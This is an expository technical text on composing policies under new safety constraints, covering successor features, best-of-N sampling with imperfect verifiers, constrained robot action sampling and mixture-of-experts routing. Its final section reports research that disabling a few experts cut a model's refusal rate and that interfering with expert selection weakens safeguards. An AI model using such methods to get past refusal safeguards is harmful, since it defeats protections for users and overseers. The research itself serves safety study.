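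In the corridors, whether max-following does better depends on how it breaks a tie. At the start, A and B both have an expected cost of 1, so max-following may let either of them drive first. If B goes first, A takes over in corridor 2 and the trip has a cost of 0. If A goes first, it keeps driving in corridor 2 and the trip has a cost of 1. Hussing and colleagues note that ties can lead to max-following policies with different returns. Here a tiny error in either estimate would break the tie and could remove the whole benefit of switching.

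Switching also takes the robot into states that a member would rarely reach on its own, where old measurements of that member may be poor. Hussing and colleagues propose an algorithm that builds the combined policy one step at a time. It runs the combination so far, hands control to each member in turn, and records how well each one finishes. On simulated robot-arm tasks, the combined policy was at least as good as the members in every case, and much better in several. The drawback for safety is that every member has to control the robot from the new states, including members that will do something forbidden.

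### Successor features and generalized policy improvement

Measuring every policy again for each new requirement would be slow. Barreto, Dabney and colleagues (2016), in *Successor Features for Transfer in Reinforcement Learning*, avoid this by separating what a policy does from how much each thing matters. They describe each step by a list of *features* $\phi$, such as minutes used and wet floors crossed, and write the reward as a weighted sum $\phi^\top w$. The weights $w$ work like a price list. A policy's *successor features* $\psi^\pi(s,a)$ are the discounted totals of each feature that one can expect after taking action $a$ in state $s$ and then following $\pi$. The expected total reward, called the *action value*, is then

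$$Q^\pi(s,a) = \psi^\pi(s,a)^\top w$$

Direct averages 6 minutes and 0.30 wet crossings per delivery. If the hospital deducts one point per minute and nothing for crossings, Direct scores −6 and beats the other styles. If it also deducts 100 points per crossing, Direct scores −36, Cautious −21 and Quiet −13, so the ranking reverses without any new driving.

*Generalized policy improvement* uses these predictions to choose actions. In each state it considers every possible action followed by every stored policy, and takes the action with the highest predicted value:

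$$\pi(s) \in \arg\max_a \max_i \tilde{Q}^{\pi_i}(s,a)$$

The tilde marks an estimate. If no estimate is wrong by more than $\epsilon$, Barreto and colleagues prove that

$$Q^\pi(s,a) \ge \max_i Q^{\pi_i}(s,a) - \frac{2\epsilon}{1-\gamma}$$

With perfect estimates, the new policy does at least as well as every stored policy from every state.

This method avoids the tie in the corridors. At corridor 1, "keep right, then let A drive" has a predicted cost of 0, and the three alternatives have predicted costs of 1, 1 and 2. So the robot keeps right in corridor 1 and left in corridor 2.

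Unlike pure switching, generalized policy improvement can take an action that no stored policy would take in that state. If one such action were enough to avoid the wet entrance, the method would find it given accurate values. But suppose the ramp requires two, turning onto it and then staying on it, and both A and B would turn back at its foot. The prediction for "turn onto the ramp, then let A drive" would include a U-turn and a wet crossing, so the ramp would seem to add only delay. The method would miss this safe route because it considers only one departure from the stored policies before assuming that one of them takes over.

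### How far the guarantee reaches

A second theorem by Barreto and colleagues compares the new policy with the best possible one. It assumes that each stored policy is optimal for the task on which it was trained:

$$L \le \frac{2}{1-\gamma}\big(\phi_{\max}\,d + \epsilon\big), \qquad d = \min_j \lVert w_i - w_j\rVert$$

$L$ is the loss, or how much less reward the combined policy earns on new task $i$ than that task's optimal policy, for any starting state and first action. The reward weights are $w_i$ for the new task and $w_j$ for stored task $j$, and $d$ is the distance from $w_i$ to the nearest $w_j$. $\phi_{\max}$ is the length of the longest feature vector, and $\epsilon$ is again the largest estimation error. The factor in front reflects how mistakes can add up over a long run. It is 20 when $\gamma$ is 0.9 and 200 when $\gamma$ is 0.99.

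This bound gives only a weak guarantee for new safety requirements. If training included no penalty for wet floors, their weight was 0 in every stored task. A new penalty of 20 points puts the new task at least 20 away from all of them, and a stricter hospital's penalty of 100 puts its task at least 100 away.

The bound also quickly becomes too loose to be informative. When rewards lie between 0 and 1 and $\gamma$ is 0.99, no policy can earn more than 100 in total. Once the bracket reaches 0.5, the bound only limits the loss to 100, which no policy can exceed anyway.

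In practice, transfer often works much better than this worst case. Barreto and colleagues tested the method on 250 navigation tasks in which the rewards for different objects changed. The method earned more than twice the average return of an earlier method for reusing policies. A simulated arm trained on 4 target positions also performed well on 8 others. These tests measured reward, though, and did not impose any constraints on the policy.

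All of this assumes that someone chose the right features. *Direct*, *Cautious* and *Quiet* come from a time when nobody was thinking about wet floors, so their successor features may not count them at all. Barreto, Borsa and colleagues (2018), in *Transfer in Deep Reinforcement Learning Using Successor Features and Generalised Policy Improvement*, extend the bound to rewards that the features cannot express:

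$$\lVert Q^* - Q^\pi\rVert_\infty \le \frac{2}{1-\gamma}\Big(\lVert r - r_i\rVert_\infty + \min_j\lVert r_i - r_j\rVert_\infty + \epsilon\Big)$$

Here $r$ is the true reward, $r_i$ is a stand-in that the features can express, $r_j$ is the reward of stored task $j$, and $\lVert\cdot\rVert_\infty$ is the largest difference over all states and actions. The new first term measures the part of the true reward that the features cannot express.

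That term is large when the features omit wet floors. Take two stretches of corridor that look identical in the features, one wet with a cost of 1 and one dry with a cost of 0. Any stand-in must give both the same number, so it is wrong by at least 0.5 on one of them. That error alone brings the bound to $1/(1-\gamma)$, the highest total cost possible if each step costs at most 1. *A Reward-Free Viewpoint on Multi-Objective Reinforcement Learning* (2026) also notes that predefined features can miss important aspects of the environment. It adds that successor features can evaluate old policies quickly under a new reward but don't directly yield an optimal policy for it.

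### Why "as good as the best member" does not mean safe

In *Is Per-Agent Policy Composition Safe?*, Zhao and Li (2026) call a way of combining policies safe if the result is never worse than the best policy in the library. This definition is reasonable but relative. A combination that only matches Quiet's two wet crossings per 100 deliveries can meet it and still break a limit of one per 100.

A further problem is that when the score combines speed and safety, a policy can meet the guaranteed score and still be unsafe. Suppose the hospital deducts one point per minute and 10 per wet crossing. Direct scores −9, Cautious −10.2 and Quiet −11.2. The guaranteed score is therefore at least −9, which Direct achieves while crossing 30 wet floors per 100 deliveries. In *Safety-Constrained Policy Transfer with Successor Features*, Feng, Zhang and colleagues (2022) make the general point that a naive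 use of generalized policy improvement doesn't guarantee that the new policy will meet the constraints.

Their algorithm searches for the right penalty for violations. It starts with a penalty of zero, raises it while the best-scoring stored policy exceeds the limit, and lowers it when that policy is below the limit. With the hospital's figures and a limit of 5 per 100, the penalty would settle at 20 points per crossing. At that penalty, Cautious and Quiet score equally, which is why a mixture of the two was the fastest way to meet the limit. In a simulated four-room world, estimating the penalty led to fewer failures than fixing it at 0 or 1. The method generally had the fewest failures of those Feng and colleagues compared, though it still had some during learning.

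The theory behind the search for a penalty weight assumes that some mixture of the stored policies meets the safety limit. With a single limit, this requires at least one stored policy to meet it alone, because a mixture can't be safer than its safest member. The assumption therefore amounts to behavioural coverage. If it fails, the weight keeps rising until the algorithm runs out of updates, but the algorithm still returns a weight and the robot still acts. The resulting behaviour may be acceptable, since choosing actions state by state can do better than every mixture, but the theory no longer supports it.

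Entering a new cost faster doesn't remove this difficulty. *Constrained Reinforcement Learning Using Successor Representations* (2026) keeps the learned dynamics fixed and replaces only the cost component, so a system can respond quickly to an unforeseen requirement. In simple grid worlds, this method performed about as well as existing ones. The operator can then learn the new requirement's cost sooner, but the system still can't meet the requirement if no available behaviour does.

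Estimation error matters more for a strict limit than for ordinary performance. Suppose the action values count only wet crossings, and $\gamma$ is 0.99. An error of 0.001 crossings in the estimates can loosen the guarantee by 0.2 crossings per delivery, four times the hospital's limit of 0.05. The actual loss will usually be smaller, but few operators know their $\epsilon$, which is the largest error over all states, actions and policies. Shrirao, Priyadarshi and Diddigi (2026), in *Full-Gradient Successor Feature Learning for Multi-Task Transfer in Reinforcement Learning*, point out that the usual training method is generally not guaranteed to converge with neural networks, and that unreliable estimates undermine the improvement guarantee. Taking the highest of many estimates also favours those that happen to be too optimistic.

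The guarantee also concerns average reward. *Risk-Aware Transfer in Reinforcement Learning using Successor Features* (2021) shows that it can fail when the goal is to avoid large swings in outcome but the stored values record only expected reward. Evaluating the stored policies by the risk-sensitive goal restores the guarantee.

### When the environment changes

Successor features record what happened under particular physical conditions. If the hospital changes its floor polish and the wheels start to slip, the old totals may be wrong even if the prices stay the same. Nikulski, Jonsson and colleagues (2026), in *Robust Successor Features*, extend the earlier bound to this case. They assume that the environment's responses are also weighted sums of known components, with weights $p$ for the new task and $q$ for a stored one. The stored task's price list is $z$:

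$$Q^* - Q^\pi \le \frac{2}{1-\gamma}\Big(\phi_{\max}\min_{(z,q)}\Big[\lVert w-z\rVert + \frac{\kappa_{pq}}{1-\gamma}\lVert z\rVert\Big] + \frac{\gamma\,\phi_{\max}\lVert w\rVert}{(1-\gamma)^2}\max_{(z,q)}\kappa_{pq} + \lVert w\rVert\,\rho_{\mathcal C}\Big)$$

The number $\kappa_{pq}$, between 0 and 2, limits how differently the two environments can respond to the same action, and $\rho_{\mathcal C}$ is the largest error in the learned features. If all the environments have the same dynamics, every $\kappa_{pq}$ is 0 and the bound reduces to the earlier one for changes in reward.

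The minimum in the bound is small if just one stored task resembles the new one in both prices and dynamics, but the maximum is small only if every stored task has dynamics similar to the new one's. This is because any stored policy might supply the prediction that determines the next action. Adding a policy trained on very different floors can weaken the guarantee, even if another stored policy fits the new floor perfectly. At $\gamma = 0.9$, with the sizes of $\phi_{\max}$ and $w$ set to 1, the bound multiplies the largest mismatch by 1,800.

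Nikulski and colleagues tested the method on a 3-by-4 grid with a good exit, a bad exit and random sideways slips. They gave the system the true rewards and dynamics. After training on four combinations of slipperiness and step penalty, it chose the best action in 93.6% of states on average across a wide range of other combinations, compared with 86.7% for a method that didn't model the dynamics. For safety, it would also matter whether the remaining errors occurred next to the bad exit or in the middle of the grid.

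Zhao and Li prove that when each robot in a team recombines its own stored policies independently, the team can do worse than under any policy in the library. A robot's teammates are part of its environment, and its values are calculated on the assumption that they will behave as they did during training. That assumption fails when the teammates are also recombining their policies. The team can do worse even if each robot's reward depends only on its own action. Switching the whole team to one jointly trained policy restores the guarantee, but the team can then no longer give different robots different goals.

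### Why blending has no such guarantee

Choosing among policies at random averages their occupancies, and therefore their costs. Averaging their actions does not average their costs. The robot that drove down the middle of both corridors did this and incurred twice the cost of either policy alone. Averaging a left swerve and a right swerve can also steer a robot into the obstacle.

Another approach is to average the policies' action values and act on the result. Hunt, Barreto and colleagues (2019), in *Composing Entropic Policies using Divergence Correction*, show that this overestimates the achievable return, because it assumes that the robot can collect the best returns of both policies at once. The assumption is nearly right when one policy goes left and the other goes up, and a diagonal path works well, but when one goes left and the other goes right, the blended policy does not commit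 to either direction. Generalized policy improvement does well when the robot must choose between left and right, but does not consistently take the diagonal path when left and up can be combined.

Generalized policy improvement and blending can both miss a good compromise. In one set of tests by Hunt and colleagues, the first task gave a reward of 1 at one location, the second gave 1 at another, and both gave 0.75 at a third. When the tasks are weighted equally, the first two locations are worth 0.5 each and the third is worth 0.75. A simulated arm using either method mostly reached for one of the locations worth 0.5, because the third was not the best location for either original task. With a simulated walking robot, generalized policy improvement almost always found the better location, while blending did not.

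Hunt and colleagues correct the blend by learning how strongly the two policies will disagree in future states and subtracting that from the averaged values. When the calculations are exact, this recovers the best policy for the combined task. The correction requires another round of learning, however, so the operator is no longer just choosing among finished policies.

The effect of averaging the weights of two neural networks is even harder to predict. A network's actions don't change in proportion to its weights, so the averaged network is a new policy whose occupancy could lie anywhere in the polytope. It may be safer or less safe than both originals, so the hospital would have to test it like any newly trained policy.

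## Can drawing more samples from one model supply a missing behaviour?

Choosing among policies at random only averages their losses, because the operator commits to one before seeing what it does. In *best-of-N* sampling, the operator chooses after seeing the results, by drawing N outputs from one model, scoring them all, and returning the one with the best score. The model stays the same, and the policy set is now every output it could produce. Because that set is so large, it is easy to mistake a missing behaviour for one that would turn up with enough draws.

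Suppose each output has probability $p$ of being adequate, independently of the others. The chance that at least one of N outputs is adequate is

$$1-(1-p)^N$$

For $p = 0.001$, the chance of drawing at least one adequate output is about 9.5% at N = 100 and 95% at N = 3,000. For $p = 0$, it is zero for any N. Language models assign some tiny probability to almost any text, so $p$ may not be exactly zero, but at $p = 10^{-12}$ reaching 95% would take about 3 trillion draws. An operator who draws 3,000 outputs and finds nothing adequate can be fairly confident that $p$ is below 0.001, but can't tell whether the behaviour is rare or absent.

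A model's average success rate is a poor guide to $p$ for a particular request. *Sample, Mix, or Verify?* (Iyengar, 2026) reports that Llama-3-8B-Instruct, a small language model, solves an average problem from a mathematics benchmark 27% of the time. If every problem were equally hard, ten attempts would solve 96% of them. Using the measured rate for each problem, the figure is only 61%, because the model almost never solves 44 of the 128 problems. With many more attempts, the share of problems with at least one correct answer reached 98%, so the model could solve most of those 44, but only rarely. A second model, Gemma-7B, tended to fail on the same problems, so adding it to the pool would help less than its average score suggests.

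### When the verifier makes mistakes

Llama's most common answer was right on only about 43% of those same problems, although nearly all of them had a correct answer among the attempts.

Iyengar derives an exact formula for a verifier that accepts adequate outputs with probability $\tau$ and inadequate ones with probability $f$. If the system returns one of the accepted outputs at random, the chance that it returns an adequate one is

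$$S_N = \frac{\tau p}{s}\Big(1-(1-s)^N\Big), \qquad s = \tau p + f(1-p)$$

where $s$ is the chance that the verifier accepts any given draw. The bracket is the chance that it accepts at least one of the N draws, and the fraction is the share of accepted outputs that are adequate. Drawing more outputs increases only the bracket.

Suppose a verifier accepts every adequate output and only 1% of inadequate ones. If each draw has probability $p = 0.001$ of being adequate, 100,000 draws contain about 100 adequate outputs and 99,900 inadequate ones. The verifier accepts all of the adequate outputs and about 999 of the inadequate ones, so about 91% of the outputs it accepts are inadequate. If $p = 0$, every output it accepts is inadequate.

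| | Rare behaviour ($p = 0.001$), N = 100 | Rare, N = 3,000 | Absent behaviour ($p = 0$), N = 100 | Absent, N = 3,000 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| At least one adequate draw | 9.5% | 95% | 0% | 0% |
| System returns an adequate output | 6.1% | 9.1% | 0% | 0% |
| System returns an inadequate output | 60.8% | 90.9% | 63.4% | nearly 100% |
| Verifier accepts nothing | 33.1% | nearly 0% | 36.6% | nearly 0% |

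When the behaviour is absent, the best possible outcome is that the verifier accepts nothing, because the operator then learns that something is wrong. Extra draws make this outcome less likely. With 3,000 draws, the verifier almost always approves an ordinary-looking output, and the system returns it with no sign of failure. When the behaviour is present but rare, at $p = 0.001$, the operator would have to cut false acceptances from 1 in 100 to 1 in 10,000 to make about nine in ten accepted outputs adequate.

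Taking a majority vote among several judges helps only if they make different mistakes. In Iyengar's data, a third of the wrong answers on one mathematics test were accepted by at least six of eight language-model judges. Majority voting on that test increased false acceptances by a larger factor than correct ones, so a smaller share of the accepted answers was correct. It did not have this effect on a set of science questions.

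When a model needs many attempts to pass an automatic verifier, the pass is more likely to be false. In *Mining or Synthesis?*, Rao, Yu and colleagues (2026) had human experts recheck mathematics solutions that had passed such a verifier. The experts rejected 28% of the solutions to problems on which two attempts had produced both a pass and a fail, and 49% of the solutions to problems that had taken five to eight attempts to get a first pass. Two language models that rechecked solutions from the five-to-eight-attempt group rejected only 24% and 13%, so an operator who used another model to audit the verifier could badly underestimate its errors.

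### Coverage and flawed scores

Many best-of-N systems score outputs with a *reward model*, which predicts how good a reply is. Huang, Block and colleagues (2025), in *Is Best-of-N the Best of Them?*, ask how well any selection method can do when those predictions contain errors. They compare the result with a hypothetical better model, $\pi^\star$, and measure how well the base model $\pi_{\text{ref}}$ covers its replies to a prompt $x$ with a *coverage coefficient*:

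$$C^{\pi^\star}(x) = \mathbb{E}_{y\sim\pi^\star(\cdot\mid x)}\left[\frac{\pi^\star(y\mid x)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y\mid x)}\right]$$

The fraction measures how many times more likely a reply $y$ is under the better model than under the base model, and the coefficient is the average of this fraction over the better model's replies. If the better model always gives the same reply, and the base model gives that reply with probability $p$, the coefficient is $1/p$. It is 1,000 for $p = 0.001$ and infinite for $p = 0$, so a high coefficient means poor coverage.

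Let $\varepsilon^2$ be the reward model's average squared error on replies drawn from the base model. Huang and colleagues prove that for any selection method and any $C^\star$ of at least 16, up to the largest coefficient possible for that base model, there is a case with a coefficient of at most $C^\star$ in which

$$J(\pi^\star) - J(\hat\pi) \ge \tfrac14\sqrt{C^\star\,\varepsilon^2}$$

Here $J$ is the expected true reward and $\hat\pi$ is whatever the selection method produces. If rewards run from 0 to 1 and $\varepsilon$ is 0.02, the unavoidable loss is 0.05 at $C^\star = 100$ and 0.16 at $C^\star = 1{,}000$. More computation can't reduce this loss. The bound describes a worst case, so the loss may be smaller with a particular reward model, but an operator who knows only the average error can't count on that.

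The average error is a poor guide because rare replies barely affect it. If one reply in 10,000 is worthless but gets a perfect score by mistake, this adds only 0.0001 to the average squared error. Best-of-100 will draw such a reply about 1% of the time and best-of-10,000 about 63% of the time, and the reply will have the top score whenever it is drawn.

For best-of-N, Huang and colleagues bound the loss, up to a constant factor, by

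$$R_{\max}\,\frac{C^{\pi^\star}\log(R_{\max}/\varepsilon)}{N} + \sqrt{N\varepsilon^2}$$

where $R_{\max}$ is the highest possible reward. The first term falls as N grows, because good replies become likelier to appear. The second rises, because badly scored replies do too. Results can therefore improve at first and then get worse, and the best N depends on quantities that the operator usually doesn't know.

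The paper's remedy, *InferenceTimePessimism*, caps how many times more likely any reply can become than it was under the base model. It uses the sampled scores to set a threshold, then accepts replies at random, with a probability proportional to how far each score exceeds the threshold. If the cap is 20, the operator gets the worthless reply above at most 0.2% of the time, however many outputs they draw. With the right setting, the method matches the lower bound up to a constant factor, and its guarantee doesn't weaken as N grows.

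The cap has a drawback when a new requirement calls for rare behaviour. If an adequate reply has a probability of 0.1%, a cap of 20 keeps it from rising above 2%. A cautious selector can't distinguish a rare good reply from a rare scoring mistake, so it has to limit both.

In tests with the small model Phi-3-Mini and 8,192 draws, the benefit depended on the reward model. With the weakest reward model, best-of-N lowered accuracy on school mathematics by 5.6% relative to the base model, while the cautious method raised it by 0.9%. With the strongest, best-of-N raised accuracy by 13.1% and the cautious method by 12.4%. Many of the differences across the tests were not statistically significant.

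Sriraman and Block (2026), in *Revisiting the (Sub)Optimality of Best-of-N for Inference-Time Alignment*, use a different measure of success, the *win rate*, which is how often a selected reply beats one drawn from the base model. They prove that best-of-N with a well-chosen N is essentially optimal by this measure, although too large an N still does harm. Their simpler remedy is to pick at random from the top $1/M$ of the scores instead of taking the highest. The win rate is limited as a measure of safety because a reply can beat the base model's usual replies and still break the requirement.

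Coverage still matters under this measure. Sriraman and Block's lower bound is the sum of a coverage term and an error term, which is the scoring error multiplied by $M$. For an ideal reply with probability 0.001, the coverage term is 0.9 at $M = 100$ and reaches zero only at $M = 1{,}000$, where the error term is ten times larger than at $M = 100$. *Inference-Time Nash Alignment* (2026) finds that poor coverage is more harmful when judges have pairwise preferences that may not fit any single score. The unavoidable loss then grows in proportion to a coverage coefficient instead of its square root.

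### A robot meets a new obstacle

A robot's action is a list of numbers, so engineers can change those numbers as well as sample a new action. Bhattacharya and colleagues do both in CS-Pi, their method for situations such as the wine glass next to the drawer. It works with *flow-matching* policies, which start from random noise and gradually turn it into a short sequence of motions. Different noise gives different motions, so one policy may produce several ways of reaching for an apple. The operator specifies the safe actions only at deployment. The chosen action should also be *plausible*, meaning that the policy might well have produced it, because the robot relies on the policy's learned behaviour to complete the task.

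In the main simulated test, a robot arm must move a small cube from a shelf to a table while avoiding obstacles that were absent during training. Engineers already had three common ways to impose such a constraint.

*Rejection* redraws complete actions until one is safe, which is best-of-N with a safety check as the score. Every draw is plausible, but safe draws may be rare. Even with up to 100 draws at a time, rejection completed the shelf task safely in only 35% of attempts and ran the network about 32 times as often as CS-Pi did.

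*Projection* takes one draw and moves it to the nearest safe action. It is quick, and the arm collided in only 6% of attempts, but moving the arm away from an obstacle often moved it away from the cube too.

*Gradient guidance* steers the action while it is still forming. The policy's half-finished action is too noisy for a collision check, so guidance checks an estimate of the finished one, which is the average of everything it might still become. Suppose the obstacle is at position 0, passing on the left is −1 and passing on the right is +1. If both are equally likely, their average is 0, and the estimated path goes straight through the obstacle. Guidance needs the average slope of the collision cost $L$ over the possible finished actions $a$, but it computes the slope at their average:

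$$\mathbb{E}[\nabla L(a)] \approx \nabla L(\mathbb{E}[a])$$

The slope at 0 may not point towards either safe route. Averaging joint angles can fail just as badly. Bhattacharya and colleagues show two arm postures that place the gripper within 0.02 mm of the same point, but the average of the two places it 31 cm away.

CS-Pi combines rejection and projection in a loop:

1. Draw an action from the policy.
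2. Find the nearest safe action, $a_c$, and measure its distance $\delta$ from the draw. If $\delta$ is almost zero, execute the draw.
3. Otherwise, mix $a_c$ with fresh noise $\epsilon$: $a_n = n\,a_c + (1-n)\,\epsilon$, where $n = k/(k+\delta)$.
4. Let the unmodified policy turn this mixture into a new action, and return to step 2.

The further a draw is from safety, the more noise it gets, so the policy has more freedom to take another route, while a nearly safe draw changes only slightly. The setting $k$ moves the loop between rejection, at very small values, and projection, at very large ones.

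| Method | Shelf: safe success | Shelf: collisions | Real arm: safe success |
|---|---|---|---|
| No constraint | 3% | 80% | 10% |
| Gradient guidance | 32% | 1% | 25% |
| Projection | 55% | 6% | 40% |
| CS-Pi | 81% | 3% | 55% |

The shelf result is fairly reliable. Four repeat evaluations of CS-Pi gave between 71% and 79%, lower than the headline figure but well above projection's result. Each method also had 20 trials at putting an apple on a plate with the real arm. CS-Pi succeeded in 11 and projection in 8, a difference that could easily be due to chance.

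In a smaller experiment, the policy had two clusters of possible actions, and an obstacle completely blocked one of them. CS-Pi moved 86% of the blocked draws to the open cluster, while projection left all of them at the edge of the blocked cluster. CS-Pi therefore makes better use of the policy's existing alternatives, but its advantage depends on the policy having one.

### When no safe draw appears

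CS-Pi stops after a set number of rounds, which was five in the shelf and real-arm tests. If the latest draw is still unsafe, the method can project it onto the safe set and execute the result. It used this fallback in 15% of planning steps on the shelf and 5% on the real arm. In a simulated test with 16 spherical obstacles, it used the fallback in 47% of tasks, and removing the fallback cut safe success from 92% to 70%.

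Unlike redrawing, projection can produce an action that the policy would never produce, but the nearest safe action may be useless. If the hospital's delivery robot never learned to use the ramp, projection might keep it off the wet floor by leaving it against a wall, with the medicine undelivered. Römer, Balletshofer and colleagues (2025), in *From Demonstrations to Safe Deployment*, warn that external safety mechanisms alter actions in ways unseen in training, which can make a policy's later behaviour unpredictable. Their own filter preserves the policy's skills by keeping the robot's motion consistent with the path the policy chose, but it doesn't provide a way to discover new skills, such as using the ramp.

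Even the safety of the projected action depends on an exact calculation. On the real arm, planned motions still overlapped an obstacle by a median of 9.7 mm after the final projection. Bhattacharya and colleagues acknowledge that the projection does not certify safety on the arm.

They also note that if the policy gives safe actions almost no probability, no sampler can return an action that is both safe and plausible. They suggest monitoring the distance $\delta$ during the loop, because if it stops shrinking, the policy may have this problem. In their example, where a robot had to cross a narrow passage, $\delta$ fell from 4.1 to 2.9 and then stalled. Yet rejection sampling succeeded in 93.5% of runs in the same passage, so the policy could produce safe motions there. A stall is therefore a reason to suspect a coverage gap, but the loop may also have failed to find safe motions that the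 policy can produce.

### Reweighting what the policy already does

Another approach changes how often each plan appears. Lakshminarayanan, Phadake and colleagues (2026), in *Test-Time Constraint-Aware Diffusion Predictive Control*, give each possible plan $Y$ a penalty $\Phi(Y)$, which is zero if the plan is safe and positive otherwise. They then reweight the policy's distribution $P$:

$$Q_\beta(Y) \propto e^{-\beta\Phi(Y)}\,P(Y)$$

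Suppose safe plans have a total probability of 0.001 and every other plan has a penalty of 1. At $\beta = 10$, safe plans make up about 96% of the new distribution. As $\beta$ grows, the probability of a violation falls towards zero, and the safe plans keep the same frequencies relative to one another. The proof requires safe plans to have a positive initial probability. If that probability is zero, reweighting can only favour less serious violations.

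The method samples from $Q_\beta$ only approximately, by repeatedly adjusting the noise that goes into the policy. The search gets harder as $\beta$ grows. *MOSAIC*, by Bodmer, Rickenbach and colleagues (2026), also adjusts the noise, but sorts the finished motions by type and improves each group separately, which avoids averaging a left-hand route with a right-hand one. *MOSAIC* also penalises motions unlike those in the training data.

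Lakshminarayanan and colleagues tested their controller on a simulated arm that had learned 24 routes around obstacles from human demonstrations. They added forbidden regions in three layouts. In one layout, the unmodified policy reached the goal without a violation in 10% of runs. Generating four plans at each step and choosing among those that passed a safety check raised this to 90%, and reweighting raised it to 94%. In the mirror image of that layout the figures were 6%, 46% and 80%, and in the most restrictive layout they were 2%, 48% and 74%. Reweighting added 4 percentage points to checking alone in the first layout but 34 in its mirror image, so its benefit cannot be predicted from the amount of blocked space alone.

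If none of the four plans passes, the controller refines them for up to ten more rounds. If that fails too, it continues its previous plan for up to three steps, then makes the first move of whichever new plan's worst violation is smallest. The controller used one of these two fallbacks on about 5% of steps. The arm receives an ordinary velocity command either way.

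## What does a mixture-of-experts router do when no expert fits?

The robot controllers described above had a rule for when no plan passed the safety check. The router inside a mixture-of-experts network normally has no such rule and must pick a fixed number of experts for every piece of text, however poorly they suit it. *SEAL* (Meng, Hindriks and colleagues, 2026) reports that many widely used open models have this design, including Llama 4, Qwen3.5 and the DeepSeek family.

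### One layer, step by step

A language model splits text into *tokens*, which are words or parts of words, and passes each one through a stack of layers. The model represents each token in its context as a long list of numbers, $x$. In an ordinary model, each layer has one feed-forward network that processes every token. A mixture-of-experts layer has several of these networks, called *experts*, and a small router that selects which of them run for each token.

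Mixtral 8x7B, an open model that researchers often study, has 32 layers with eight experts each and runs two experts per token. Siddiky (2026), in *Safety-Oriented Routing Analysis of Mixtral MoE Under Benign and Harmful Prompts*, sets out the calculation:

1. The router multiplies $x$ by its learned weights $W_g$, which gives one score $s_i$ per expert.
2. It keeps the two experts with the highest scores, the set $T$, and ignores the other six.
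3. A function called *softmax* turns the two scores into positive weights that add up to 1.
4. Both experts process $x$, and the layer returns the weighted sum of their outputs.

$$y = \sum_{i\in T} w_i\,E_i(x), \qquad w_i = \frac{e^{s_i}}{\sum_{j\in T} e^{s_j}}, \qquad s = xW_g$$

Here are invented scores for two tokens:

| | Expert 1 | Expert 2 | Expert 3 | Experts 4 to 8 | Weights of experts 1 and 2 |
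|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| High scores | 6 | 5 | 1 | 0 each | 0.73 and 0.27 |
| Low scores | −6 | −7 | −11 | −12 each | 0.73 and 0.27 |

Softmax depends only on the differences between scores, so subtracting 12 from every score leaves the weights unchanged. The later layers therefore receive no sign that every score was low.

Some models apply softmax to all the experts' scores first and then keep the top few, so the weights of the chosen experts can add up to less than 1. If all eight scores were equal, each expert would get 0.125 and the chosen pair would total 0.25, so the layer would contribute less. But this shows only that no expert stood out. Subtracting 12 from every score would still leave the weights unchanged.

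A low score isn't a reliable sign of a poor match, because training rewards the router for helping to predict text, not for estimating how well an expert will do. Developers also want *load balancing*, which spreads tokens across experts so that a few don't process most of them while the others learn little. *AdaMoE* (2024) describes an earlier method that gives every expert the same number of tokens while making the overall match as good as possible. This quota may send some tokens to an expert other than their best match. *Mixture of Experts in Large Language Models* (2025) contrasts the usual arrangement, in which each token goes to its top-scoring experts, with one in which each expert picks its tokens. In the second arrangement, a token that no expert picks gets no expert processing in that layer.

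### How far the comparison with a policy set goes

In a mixture-of-experts model, the policy is the whole network, including its routers. A single expert in Mixtral only maps 4,096 numbers to 4,096 numbers and can't write a reply. In each of the 32 layers, a router picks two of eight experts separately for each token. Each layer has 28 possible pairs, so a token has $28^{32}$, or about $2\times10^{46}$, possible routes through the network.

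The network's output can differ from the average of what its experts would produce alone. Suppose one expert contributes 2, another contributes −2, and a later layer squares its input. Either expert alone leads to 4, but an equal blend leads to 0. The limits on choosing among whole policies at random therefore don't apply here, and testing experts one at a time shows little about what the network can do. But all the routes run through the same finished experts, so having many routes doesn't guarantee that any of them leads to the required behaviour.

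A mixture-of-experts router must also choose among existing experts, even when none fits. If a new requirement is written after the router is trained, the router keeps choosing by its old objective unless developers retrain it. "No expert fits" is also harder to define here, because a requirement applies to a finished reply, while each layer handles one token at a time.

### Experts that do nothing

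Some designs let the router use fewer ordinary experts. *MoE++* (2024) adds three kinds of expert that need almost no computation. A *zero expert* outputs zero, a *copy expert* returns its input unchanged, and a *constant expert* replaces the input with a learned list of numbers. If the router picks one ordinary expert and one zero expert, only the ordinary one contributes. *AdaMoE* uses *null experts* similarly, so the number of working experts can vary from token to token.

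*MoE++* uses zero experts to save computation, though they look like a way for the router to reject every expert. It uses less computation on simple tokens and more on difficult ones. If the router picks a zero expert, the most likely reason is that the token is easy, as a comma might be, not that the model is about to break a rule. The choice also stays inside the network, which continues to the next layer and produces a token as usual.

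Unlike a null expert, the "none of these" option that Hao and colleagues gave their router that chooses among whole models is the correct choice when no model in the pool can answer, and the surrounding system can act on it. An engineer could record how often null experts run and check whether this predicts unsafe replies, but there is no particular reason to expect it to.

### Does routing follow topic or safety?

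The forced choice would matter less if routers reliably sent dangerous requests to experts that handled them well. Routers respond to different features in different models. According to Siddiky, Mixtral's developers found that its routing followed grammar more than subject matter. In other models, tokens from a particular field or language tend to go to particular experts. Xiros, Damianos and colleagues argue in *Beyond Magnitude* (2026) that routers rely on representations dominated by features that all tokens share, and that this limits how far experts can specialise.

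Mixture-of-experts models route harmful and harmless requests to much the same experts. Siddiky, Zhu and Dong (2026), in *Frequency Is Not Sensitivity*, ran 500 prompts of each kind through five models. In each model, four to seven of the ten experts used most for harmful prompts were also among the ten used most for harmless ones. On a scale where 0 means identical routing and 1 means no overlap, the difference between the two groups was at most 0.041.

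Even that small difference may not be about safety, because the two groups of prompts came from different collections and probably differed in subject and style. *RASET* (2026) describes a stricter test that keeps the topic the same and changes only the intent. If refusal were mainly a routing decision, changing the intent should shift the routing about as much as changing the topic does.

Some experts matter more for refusal than others, even when routing is similar. *SAFEx* (2025) reports that disabling just 12 of the 6,144 experts in Qwen3-MoE reduced its refusal rate by 22%. Several groups have shown that attackers who can interfere with expert selection can weaken a model's safeguards. However, the important experts are difficult to identify from routing alone. In *Decomposing Refusal Steering in Mixture-of-Experts Models*, Marbut, Wheeler and Olson (2026) studied three models and concluded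 that refusal is spread unevenly across the network. The "safety experts" that stood out in routing statistics did not reliably show where the refusal signal was.

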